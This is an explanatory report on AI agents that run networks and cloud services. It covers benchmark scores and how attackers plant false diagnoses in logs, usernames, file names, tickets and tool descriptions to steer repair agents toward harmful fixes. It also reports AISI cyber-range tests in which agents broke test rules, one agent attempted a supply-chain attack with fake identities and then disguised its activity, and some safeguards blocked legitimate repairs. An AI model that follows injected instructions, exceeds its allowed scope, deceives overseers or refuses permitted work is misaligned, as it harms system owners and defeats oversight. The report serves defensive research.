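Zhou and colleagues also score safety after every command. In the routing and policy tasks, however, they mark a change as unsafe even if it only fails to help, so their score doesn't show how often agents cause damage. They do give examples of real damage. One agent assigned wrong addresses and cut working connections, although its instructions had warned against this. Another deleted a running program and interrupted the service. Agents based on GPT-4o tended to act too aggressively, while other agents often did nothing even when a safe repair existed.

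None of the three studies gives a separate rate for changes that open a security hole. The policy tasks in *NetArena* can reveal such a hole because the test reports connections that work but should be blocked, but the routing tasks cannot because their goal is for everything to reach everything. *NetConfArena* tests for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass every test and still leak routes to places that should not have them.

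Such holes may be hard for a model to detect. *NetInspector* (2026), a study of how well models check network policies, describes a rule that blocks a whole group, "dorms", and a request to allow one machine in that group. A model may treat the two as unrelated and approve both. Whether the machine gets through then depends on which rule the equipment applies first. Models that the researchers trained further for this task were more consistent but still struggled with indirect conflicts like this one.

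### Tests on cloud applications

More researchers have tested agents that keep applications running, a job known as site reliability engineering. These agents mostly repair programs and their settings on Kubernetes and rarely work on routers, so their results are only indirectly relevant to network management. However, the tests include newer models, and some include comparisons that the network studies lack.

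The early scores were low. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) first reported results on 94 scenarios, in which agents resolved 13.8% of the reliability tasks and 25.2% of the security compliance tasks. The published version has 102 scenarios and reports that agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability tasks and still 25.2% of the compliance tasks.

Claude Opus 4.7 led a successor benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (May 2026), with 47%, according to the launch article on Hugging Face. This score is not comparable with the earlier 13.8%, because agents in the newer test only have to identify the cause of a failure and no longer have to repair it.

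*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of repair. It used deliberately broken copies of three applications: an online shop, a business management system and a chat service. Agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu had an hour for each task. A repair had to keep the service healthy under continuing traffic, survive a restart or a repeat of the fault, leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted changes. Older tests were less strict. AIOpsLab, for example, requires only that every service be running afterwards. The best agent's pass rate on *Incident-Arena* was 64.3%, a rough figure because there were only 20 tasks. Some refusals also counted as failures, when a few models' cybersecurity safeguards blocked legitimate repair work.

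Agents often diagnose a fault correctly but fail to repair it, or repair it without a correct diagnosis. In *SREGym* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired more faults than it diagnosed correctly, whether or not the system also had unrelated disturbances. In one of these conditions, it repaired 78.5% of faults and correctly diagnosed 61.5%. Some of those repairs probably removed a symptom and left the cause. In R2Act, a study cited by Fu and colleagues, between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair.

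An agent can also reach a correct diagnosis partly by guessing. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another. A reviewer could not have fully confirmed those diagnoses from the evidence trace.

Fu and colleagues also cite two measurements of unsafe action. Coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations work exceeded a limit on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. In DBA-Bench, a test on live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. DBA-Bench is a rare direct comparison with people, but it tests databases, and the gap may be smaller or larger for routers.

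### From the test to the workplace

DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 85.2% doesn't reliably predict its success rate on a company's own network, because some differences between the test and the workplace make the score too high and others make it too low.

The test networks are simpler than most real ones. Liu and colleagues used small networks and did not test rollback or networks that mix equipment from several manufacturers, so their results do not cover the differences between Juniper and Cisco that Lin and colleagues describe. The repair study used large networks, but its configurations are synthetic. Zhou and colleagues warn that real systems also have missing measurements and hidden dependencies, and they do not claim that success in an emulator shows an agent is ready for use.

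Faults are also more clearly defined in the tests than in real networks. In the repair tests, researchers put a known fault into the network, so the agent always has something to find. Asadli and colleagues even let the agent request a list of every property that had failed. The agent at the 200-device company may instead start with a message that card payments are slow, when the real fault is at the bank. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 200 scenarios in which they receive an unreliable ticket from a user. It treats avoiding false alarms as essential, since an agent that "repairs" a healthy network can only make it worse.

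Agents lose no marks for mistakes they fix before a test ends. An agent can try a command, see it fail and try another until it runs out of turns. In the run with the four routers, Aria had no route to P3 for more than 30 seconds, but the run still earned full marks because *NetConfArena* scores only the final state. On a live network, a bad intermediate command could also cut the agent's own connection.

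However, the models tested are mostly old or small. None of the three network studies tested the strongest 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which would probably score higher. The turn limits also lower the scores of agents that might otherwise have finished. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of turns in 23.5% of its runs, and in about half of those runs, the network was already correct but the agent had not submitted. A company can allow more time, supply its own manuals and restrict the agent to a few familiar repairs.

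The network studies also have no human comparison, so they don't show whether 85.2% is better or worse than a junior engineer's score. The scores are more useful for choosing between models. Liu and colleagues divided their tasks into 16 subjects, and the models ranked in much the same order in most of them.

### Rising averages and rare errors

If the agent at the 200-device company improves from 90% success to 99%, and the company responds by letting it make 2,000 changes a month instead of 100, failures double from 10 a month to 20. Most of them might take an engineer an hour to fix, and one might send a faulty template to all three sites, but each counts as one failure in the success rate.

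When Asadli and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3.5-9B more steps, its fix score generally rose, but so did the rate at which it broke things that had worked. They suspect that it lost track of its earlier work in long runs.

Small tests can hide such differences. Zhou and colleagues calculate the 95% margin of error for a success rate p measured on N tasks as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). At a 50% success rate, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 tasks and 1.4 points for 5,000. One of their GPT-4o agents and one of their Qwen agents looked about equally correct and safe on 150 policy tasks, but the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe on 2,000 tasks.

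If an agent makes no severe errors in testing, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if such errors could never happen. Statisticians instead use the rule that after N independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. An agent with no severe errors on 480 tasks could therefore still make one in 0.6% of changes, or about 12 a month at the company above. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a severe error.

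Even those numbers are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the tests are independent and resemble the real work. The 480 tasks in *NetConfArena* come from only 96 templates. Results still varied a great deal between versions of the same template, so an agent that succeeds once may fail when the addresses change. More tests of the same kind would not reveal an error that depends on conditions missing from all of them. Microsoft's defective gateway fix ran on real traffic for more than three months before the load that triggered the defect occurred.

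## Attack experiments: misleading an agent through the data it reads

Most benchmarks give the agent evidence, such as logs, that may be incomplete but that nobody has written to deceive it. On a real network, outsiders supply part of what the logs contain, and researchers have tested whether someone without an account can use this to steer an agent. In the most detailed study, about 90% of attempts succeeded. Most of these experiments tested agents that repair web applications and cloud services. One used network-operations tasks, and none gave an agent control of real routers.

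### How an outsider's words reach the agent

Suppose someone on the internet opens the remote login page of the company with 200 devices and enters a username that doesn't exist. The login fails, and the server records the time, the sender's address and the username. This record helps engineers tell a forgotten password from an attempted break-in. But the username field holds whatever the person typed, which could be a whole sentence. An agent that investigates the failed logins will read that sentence next to text that the company's own equipment produced.

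Many other records work the same way. Web servers log the addresses of missing pages that visitors request, and name servers can log every name that a device looks up. When an attacker causes a system to record text of the attacker's choosing, this is called telemetry injection, and it is one route for indirect prompt injection. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page has to hope that the agent will open the page. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that logs remove this difficulty, because systems record hostile requests by design.

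The agent is vulnerable because its language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably shows which parts it should obey. Older network automation mostly took fixed sets of numbers as input. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a position paper on mobile networks, contrasts this with agents that read free text from system logs, several manufacturers' equipment and users' phones. An attacker could already falsify the numbers given to older systems, but free text also lets the attacker recommend actions to the agent.

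Developers often overlook the risk that attackers can plant text in the data an agent reads. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, built an agent that investigates intruders who touch a decoy, a cloud storage folder that no honest user has a reason to open. Cloud providers log the names of requested files exactly as the requester wrote them, so an attacker can put a message to the agent in a file name. None of the six earlier systems that Manivannan and Alharthi compared with their own treated telemetry, such as these logs, as untrusted. Their own prototype also lacks the protection they recommend, and they say no such system should go into production without it.

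### Orders and false diagnoses

An attacker can use the injected text to order the agent to do something harmful, such as ignore its rules and open the firewall. The order competes with the agent's task, and model developers have trained their models to refuse the best-known orders of this kind.

A false diagnosis can mislead an agent by appearing to help with its task. The agent at the 200-device company is investigating why logins are failing, and the injected text contains a false explanation that a recent security update caused the failures and removing it will fix them. An agent that accepts this explanation will remove the update in an attempt to do its job well.

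*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) calls this technique adversarial reward-hacking. "Reward hacking" usually means that an AI system earns a good score through a shortcut its designers did not intend. Here the attacker creates the shortcut and places it where the agent will look. The attacker's text has two parts: an explanation that fits the errors under investigation, and a remedy that follows from the explanation but weakens the system.

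### The attack on repair agents

Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker who has no account and does not know which language model the agent uses, which inputs the system logs, or whether a person approves the agent's proposals. The attack needs only a target that uses such an agent, has a public interface such as a website, and records some of what outsiders send to it.

The attacker first collects what is visible from outside, such as the type of web server, and writes an explanation and remedy that fit those details. A program then explores the website and sends faulty requests to every part that accepts input. Each request contains the explanation and remedy, since the attacker can't tell which fields will be logged. The faulty requests also produce a burst of errors, which can trigger an alert and start the agent's investigation. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker leaves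 the errors in the telemetry and waits for the next run.

On a test application that imitates a social network, 120 requests left 29 tainted records. In a demonstration on the same application, the agent first examined measurements of network errors and memory use, then reached the web server's logs at its fifth step. It blamed the errors on an outdated web server and recommended upgrading it from a software source that the attacker had named. Anyone who controls such a source can deliver any program to the server.

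The full experiment used AIOpsLab, a test environment in which agents look after complete applications on Kubernetes. The agents could read logs, measurements and request traces, and could run commands. Pasquini and colleagues varied four things:

- **The application.** They used a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service.
- **The agent's design.** A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and action. A Flash agent adds supervision of the workflow and can learn from earlier failures.
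- **The language model.** Each agent ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.
- **The harmful remedy.** The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, return a program to a version with known security flaws, or weaken a security setting.

These choices give 36 combinations. The researchers ran each one five times on a freshly installed system, for 180 attempts in all. An attempt counted as a success if the agent's final remedy matched the attacker's, whether the agent would carry it out or pass it to a person. A separate language model judged whether the two matched. The researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

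| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking service | 82% |
| ReAct agent | 91% |
| Flash agent | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Return to a flawed version | 93% |
| Malicious software source | 88% |
| Weaker security setting | 88% |

The average success rate was 90%, although the breakdown of failures lists 20, which would make it 89%. The hotel service was the hardest target because the attacker could insert text into only one kind of record, the web addresses in request traces, and standard URL encoding garbled that text. The online shop produced only about 5.5 tainted records for every 100 requests, but the attack still usually worked, so a few tainted records are evidently enough if the agent reads one of them.

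GPT-4.1 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o, and the researchers think stronger models are better at noticing that a log entry contains advice no program would write there. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time against Flash agents with GPT-4.1. An attacker can also try again, and if the attempts are independent, two in a row would both fail only about 3% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues also tested this strongest combination on a schedule, with no alert to start it, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

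To find out whether the false diagnosis mattered, the researchers replaced it with ten well-known types of injected instruction. They used the combination that had been easiest to attack and turned off the model provider's external safeguards, so that any resistance would come from the agent itself. They tried each instruction three times, and none succeeded. The agent identified the telemetry as malicious and proposed countermeasures in 53.6% of the runs, and ignored the instruction in 42.9%. With no successes in about 30 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 10% by the 3/N rule, but that is far below the false diagnosis's success rate.

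The 90% figure comes from a sandbox. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of operations agents, ranks evaluation settings in ascending order: stored data, sandboxes, silent observation of live incidents, and limited changes in production. It argues that researchers should not make claims about settings higher than those they used. In the attack experiment, the applications had no faults of their own, so the agent could not find a true explanation instead of the planted one. On a busy production system, the agent might find a real fault first, or it might never read one of the few tainted records among millions.

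### Tests on models from 2026

Pasquini and colleagues first released their study in August 2025, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old models. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) includes newer ones. Shah wrote 32 pieces of cloud telemetry containing planted harmful commands, and 10 harmless pieces for comparison. Most of the planted commands looked like ordinary repair instructions and referred to invented company procedures. Eight models acted as debugging assistants that could read the telemetry and run commands. Shah's software intercepted the commands before they could take effect.

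Each model received each item five times, giving 160 runs with planted commands and 50 without. The results below are for assistants instructed to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the planted text | Ran a dangerous command on harmless telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
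| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

The two Claude models did much better than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the runs with planted text and in none of the runs with harmless telemetry, so the text seems to have affected its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the exact planted command in 8.8% of the runs with planted text, which shows that the attack had an effect. Its overall rate of dangerous commands in those runs, 15.6%, doesn't show an effect, because the rate was about the same with harmless telemetry.

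Flagging an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a command as suspicious and removed the web address the command would have sent data to. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting. Devstral 2 justified one harmful command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution.

Shah also told the assistants to only report their findings, not fix anything. Llama still ran planted commands in 30% of runs, while every other model fell below 2%. The test counted only commands, so it doesn't show how often the reports repeated the attacker's explanation.

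These results don't prove that newer models have solved the problem. Shah planted the same texts for every model, without tailoring them to a particular system or tying them to a burst of matching errors. Against GPT-4o, 52.5% of Shah's attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of those by Pasquini and colleagues. The two studies define success differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 might also do worse against a tailored false diagnosis. Shah's results could also overstate the risk, because his assistants could run any command, and he warns that companies may give their agents fewer tools. Developers have already replaced all the models in the table or probably will, so the ranking will soon be out of date.

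Older results can overstate or understate how often attacks succeed. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research on prompt injection and compared it with a real model, GPT-4o-mini. For one task, the simulator predicted that plain orders would succeed 92% of the time, but none succeeded with the real model.

### Filters and warnings

Several companies offer prompt-injection filters, which scan text for hidden instructions before an agent reads it. Pasquini and colleagues ran three such filters on every line their agents received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the false diagnoses. DataSentinel, a filter from academic researchers, caught 15%. None of the three flagged clean text.

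Shah's results were similar. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source filter from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless item. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of an agent's tools. Yet the filters flagged the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log format. Developers train filters mainly on blunt orders, and Shah thinks timestamps, service names and error codes make the text look like routine operations. He reported the failure to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its AI safety filters.

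A company can also warn the model or clean up its input. Pandey and Bhujang tested such measures on an assistant for security analysts, which had no tools and could only label, summarise or recommend. For each test, they generated 120 log entries showing real attacks and added text meant to make the attacks look harmless. Plain orders to label an attack as harmless never worked, but a false claim that a security administrator had already approved the entry hid 68% of the attacks.

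When the researchers marked each field as untrusted data and warned the model about it, the false claim of authority hid only 15%. Also restricting the model to a few fixed answers raised the figure to 33%, because the model took the claim into account before choosing an answer. Across all tasks and types of text, the attacks succeeded an average of 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence.

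Summaries were the weakest point. Text that imitated the end of a log entry followed by an official verdict distorted 96% of summaries when no defence was in place and 38% with the strongest defence. Nearly all the distorted summaries left the attack out or described it in milder terms rather than calling it harmless outright, so a program that searches for false "harmless" labels would miss them.

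This matters for the read-only copilot, the lowest autonomy level. It can't open a firewall, but an intruder who is already inside the 200-device company could use tainted logs to keep the intrusion out of the morning summary. The Salt Typhoon attackers hid by clearing logs, which requires access to the equipment, while adding a misleading line to a log may require only a failed login.

### Whether a human approver would notice

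Pasquini and colleagues designed their attack to get past the obvious safeguard of requiring a person's approval. The attacker does not know whether a person must approve the remedy, so the remedy has to resemble a common and reasonable fix, such as returning a program to its previous version, which engineers do every week.

The agent can also make the false diagnosis more convincing than the attacker could. In the social network demonstration, the injected text blamed the web server only in general terms. The agent looked up the server's exact software version, which outsiders could not have supplied, and put it in its report as if the version supported the explanation. An approver who checks the version will find that it is correct.

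The study included no human approvers, so it did not measure how often one would accept the proposal. That probably depends largely on what the approver sees. The original log entry has a diagnosis and a recommended repair inside a username, where they plainly don't belong, but the agent's report gives the same diagnosis in fluent prose beside a correct version number. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the interface show who supplied each piece of text, and that the model cite the fields behind any conclusion that an event is harmless. The evidence trace that Bilal and colleagues propose would contain the tainted entry, but it would help only if the approver opened it and could tell which words came from outside.

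### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes everything an outsider could have written rather than trying to recognise malicious text. They reason that an agent seldom needs those words to find a technical fault.

Before the agent starts work, the defender runs the attackers' own program against the application, with a harmless marker in place of the false diagnosis. The defender then searches all the telemetry for the marker to find the places where an outsider can write. A language model drafts a template for each kind of affected record, separating the parts the application wrote from the parts a visitor supplied. A program tests each template on sample records, and the researchers recommend that a person also check the templates. The social network needed 84 templates, the hotel service 12 and the online shop 132.

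During operation, AIOpsShield processes the telemetry before the agent reads it. When a record matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces the visitor's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always receives the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused 50 failures. The original records stay intact for engineers.

The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. To test whether AIOpsShield impaired normal repair work, they gave 12 repair tasks, without any attack, to a Flash agent using GPT-4.1. They ran each task three times with AIOpsShield and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without it.

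That is a small loss, but the test could hardly have shown a large one. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time even without the defence, so its results on those could not get worse. The other seven involved two faults, a wrong port number and a missing database account, and an agent can diagnose both without knowing what visitors typed. A fault that occurs only when a customer's name contains an unusual character would be a harder test, because AIOpsShield would hide the name.

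The researchers tested AIOpsShield by repeating their earlier attacks and did not try new ones designed to get around it. The defence fails if the setup misses a place where outsiders can write, or if a record has too little structure for a template. It doesn't protect other inputs, and an attacker who gets a malicious tool into the agent's toolbox can bypass it. It also leaves the burst of errors in place, so an outsider can still start the agent and mislead it about the system's health.

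The setup may be harder for a network than for these applications. Pasquini and colleagues expect the defender to win because it can read the application's source code and knows where the logs come from. The 200-device company buys its routers and firewalls from manufacturers that rarely share their code. It would have to test each type of device to find every field that outsiders can write to, and probably repeat the tests after software updates.

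### Tickets, runbooks, tools and other agents

Network agents also read tickets, chat messages and runbooks, which are written procedures for common faults. Defenders can't remove all outside text from this input, because a ticket is useless without the user's description. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of input on tasks involving network problems such as packet loss and unstable routes. The agent received a legitimate task and one document, then chose a single tool. Its options ranged from harmless actions, such as fetching a log, to serious ones, such as changing a configuration.

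Half of the 80 attacks were blunt demands to ignore policy. The other half were subtler and used false approvals, emergencies, runbook updates or claims of a manufacturer's authority. With no defences, 82.5% of 240 runs on three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) ended in an unsafe choice. At least 65% of the blunt attacks must therefore have worked, even if all the subtle ones did. GPT-4o resisted blunt orders in telemetry, but a company that runs a small model on its own machines can't assume that its model will too. The three models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer small models may do better.

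Warning the model in its instructions, marking untrusted text and getting a second opinion from a model that hadn't seen the document reduced unsafe choices to between 10% and 26%. Blocking the configuration tool reduced them to 5% but stopped every legitimate change. The most effective defence was a gate outside the model that allowed a configuration change only if a separate approval record listed the same device, the same change and the current maintenance window. All the approved changes passed the gate, and none of the 240 attacks did, which puts the attacks' true success rate below 1.6% at 95% confidence.

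The gate works because an attacker can write "approved" in a ticket but can't create the approval record. Shayoni and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with those records. The gate also can't check whether an approval was right, so if an agent's convincing report persuades an engineer to approve a harmful change, the gate lets it through because the record is genuine. The test ended after the agent chose one tool, so it doesn't cover an agent that starts with a safe query and then reads malicious text in the answer.

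An attacker can also mislead an agent through the descriptions of its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which each tool comes with a description for the model to read. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) presents an attack in which this description leads the agent to make one extra call at the end of each job, sending the user's request and the agent's answer to a logging tool. The agent still completes the job, so the user sees no failure. At the 200-device company, such a tool could collect network diagrams and passwords from ordinary repair work. This attacker needs more access than someone who makes a failed login, because the company must first install the tool or connect to it.

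False data can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. *HunterAgent* (2026) presents an agent that reconstructs intrusions from system records, and tests it against an attacker who can add invented records of network connections. Adding 5% more records lowered the agent's precision, the share of its findings that were correct, by 8.7 percentage points. Comparing several sources of records partly offset the damage. Filters for hidden instructions would not stop this attack, because the records contain none. However, writing directly to a telemetry source requires access that an ordinary outsider lacks.

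When several agents share the work, one can pass bad information to another. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, included a hostile agent that tried to win over the others with persuasive language alone. This attack failed with every model and in every setting. But a misled agent can also pass on a false finding supported by accurate details. In many designs, one agent diagnoses the fault and another uses that diagnosis to carry out the repair. If the diagnosing agent has accepted a false explanation from a log, the repairing agent receives it as the other agent's finding, along with the correct software version, and may never see the original log entry.

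## Controlled intrusion tests: whether agents can break into networks and whether they do so unasked

An agent could also break into a network when nobody has deceived it. It would need both the ability and the inclination, which require different tests. Researchers can test ability by ordering an agent to attack a practice network, but this reveals little about inclination because the agent is following orders. Evidence of inclination comes from agents that attacked something without being told to.

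Most of the evidence on whether agents can break into networks, and whether they do so unasked, comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government organisation that tests new AI models, often before release. Its agents were all working on security tests, and none had the job of running a network.

### An attack on a simulated company

AISI measures agents' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four parts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. On the way, the agent has to explore the network, steal credentials and move from machine to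 machine. It has a security tester's usual tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps, so its seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

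AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one test range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the newer Mythos Preview's three extra successes could be luck. But it was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

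AISI explicitly told the models to attack. It also normally switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous uses of a model, to measure the most a model could do. The simulated company had no defenders or defensive software, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. An attack could therefore count as a success even if a real security team would have noticed it within minutes. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

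### A harder range

The designers of The Last Ones also planted the weaknesses the agent needed, so a way through always existed. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate sets of Windows accounts and machines for its offices, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines automatically looks for malicious activity. AISI told the agent only its objective, which was to recover the stored password data of the research network's main administrator.

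AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur gives the number of runs for the two successful models in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
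| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

After 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, but that would be a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

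A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a position AISI calls "assumed compromise". This makes the result weaker evidence about outside attackers. The flaw matters less for assessing network-management agents, because they start inside the network. They also have an administrator's account, whereas the Astra models had no login credentials.

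AISI again disabled the models' cyber safeguards and kept the range off the internet. It also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature did not work properly in the simulation. The network had no real users, no old equipment and no cloud login service. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result did not show that AI could reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

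The largest remaining gap in the test is that Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to investigate an alert and shut the intruder out. Agents may also be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at any other attack skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 59% success rate on long attack scenarios, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on tasks that measured evasion, almost the same as its predecessor. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

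### Breaking the rules of a test

All of these agents attacked targets AISI had assigned them. In July 2026, AISI also published a study of how often agents break the rules during such attacks. The study tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security puzzles in which they had to find hidden text, called flags, in simulated environments. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, each puzzle had clear rules and an intended solution.

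All five models tried to get around the rules in at least some tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counted an action as an attempt if it was out of scope or explicitly prohibited and the agent took it to achieve the goal.

These percentages alone are weak evidence about intrusion, because the definition covers harmless shortcuts as well as attacks on forbidden systems. Hunting for flags is also a well-known contest among security specialists, so a model could easily have treated the exercise as a game in which cheating hurt nobody. Still, clear rules alone did not stop any of the five models in the study from breaking them.

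### Runs on the live internet

That same month, agents in another AISI test directed actions at real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on one of two cyber ranges. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total outside the limits of the test.

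| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that others later install, as in the SolarWinds case. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

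AISI did not tell the agents to deceive anyone, but it also did not tell them to avoid deception or to use the internet only for tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. That setup let the agents reach real targets, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 1 of 35 under the same conditions.

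Agents went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21%), but a fresh agent would not necessarily do so that often. Most of the out-of-bounds actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. An agent also left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so earlier runs influenced later ones. The other five models stayed in bounds, but this is weak evidence about how they behave because they averaged only about nine runs each.

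AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, and calls its findings so far mixed. The attempt to make earlier activity look harmless suggests that the agent expected somebody to object, but an agent that believed it was playing an intruder in an exercise might have done the same.

AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

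### The September simulation

AISI then tested for the same kind of attack in an offline simulation, so that no real people were exposed to it. The agents could contact imitation software projects and imitation developers. AISI, which reported on the simulation on 28 September, tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the cyber classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed the unauthorised attack after AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts.

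GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The article doesn't give the number of runs. The percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would also fit larger totals. If each model had 48 runs, GPT-6 Astra's true rate could be from about 16% to 42%, and GPT-5.5's could be as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

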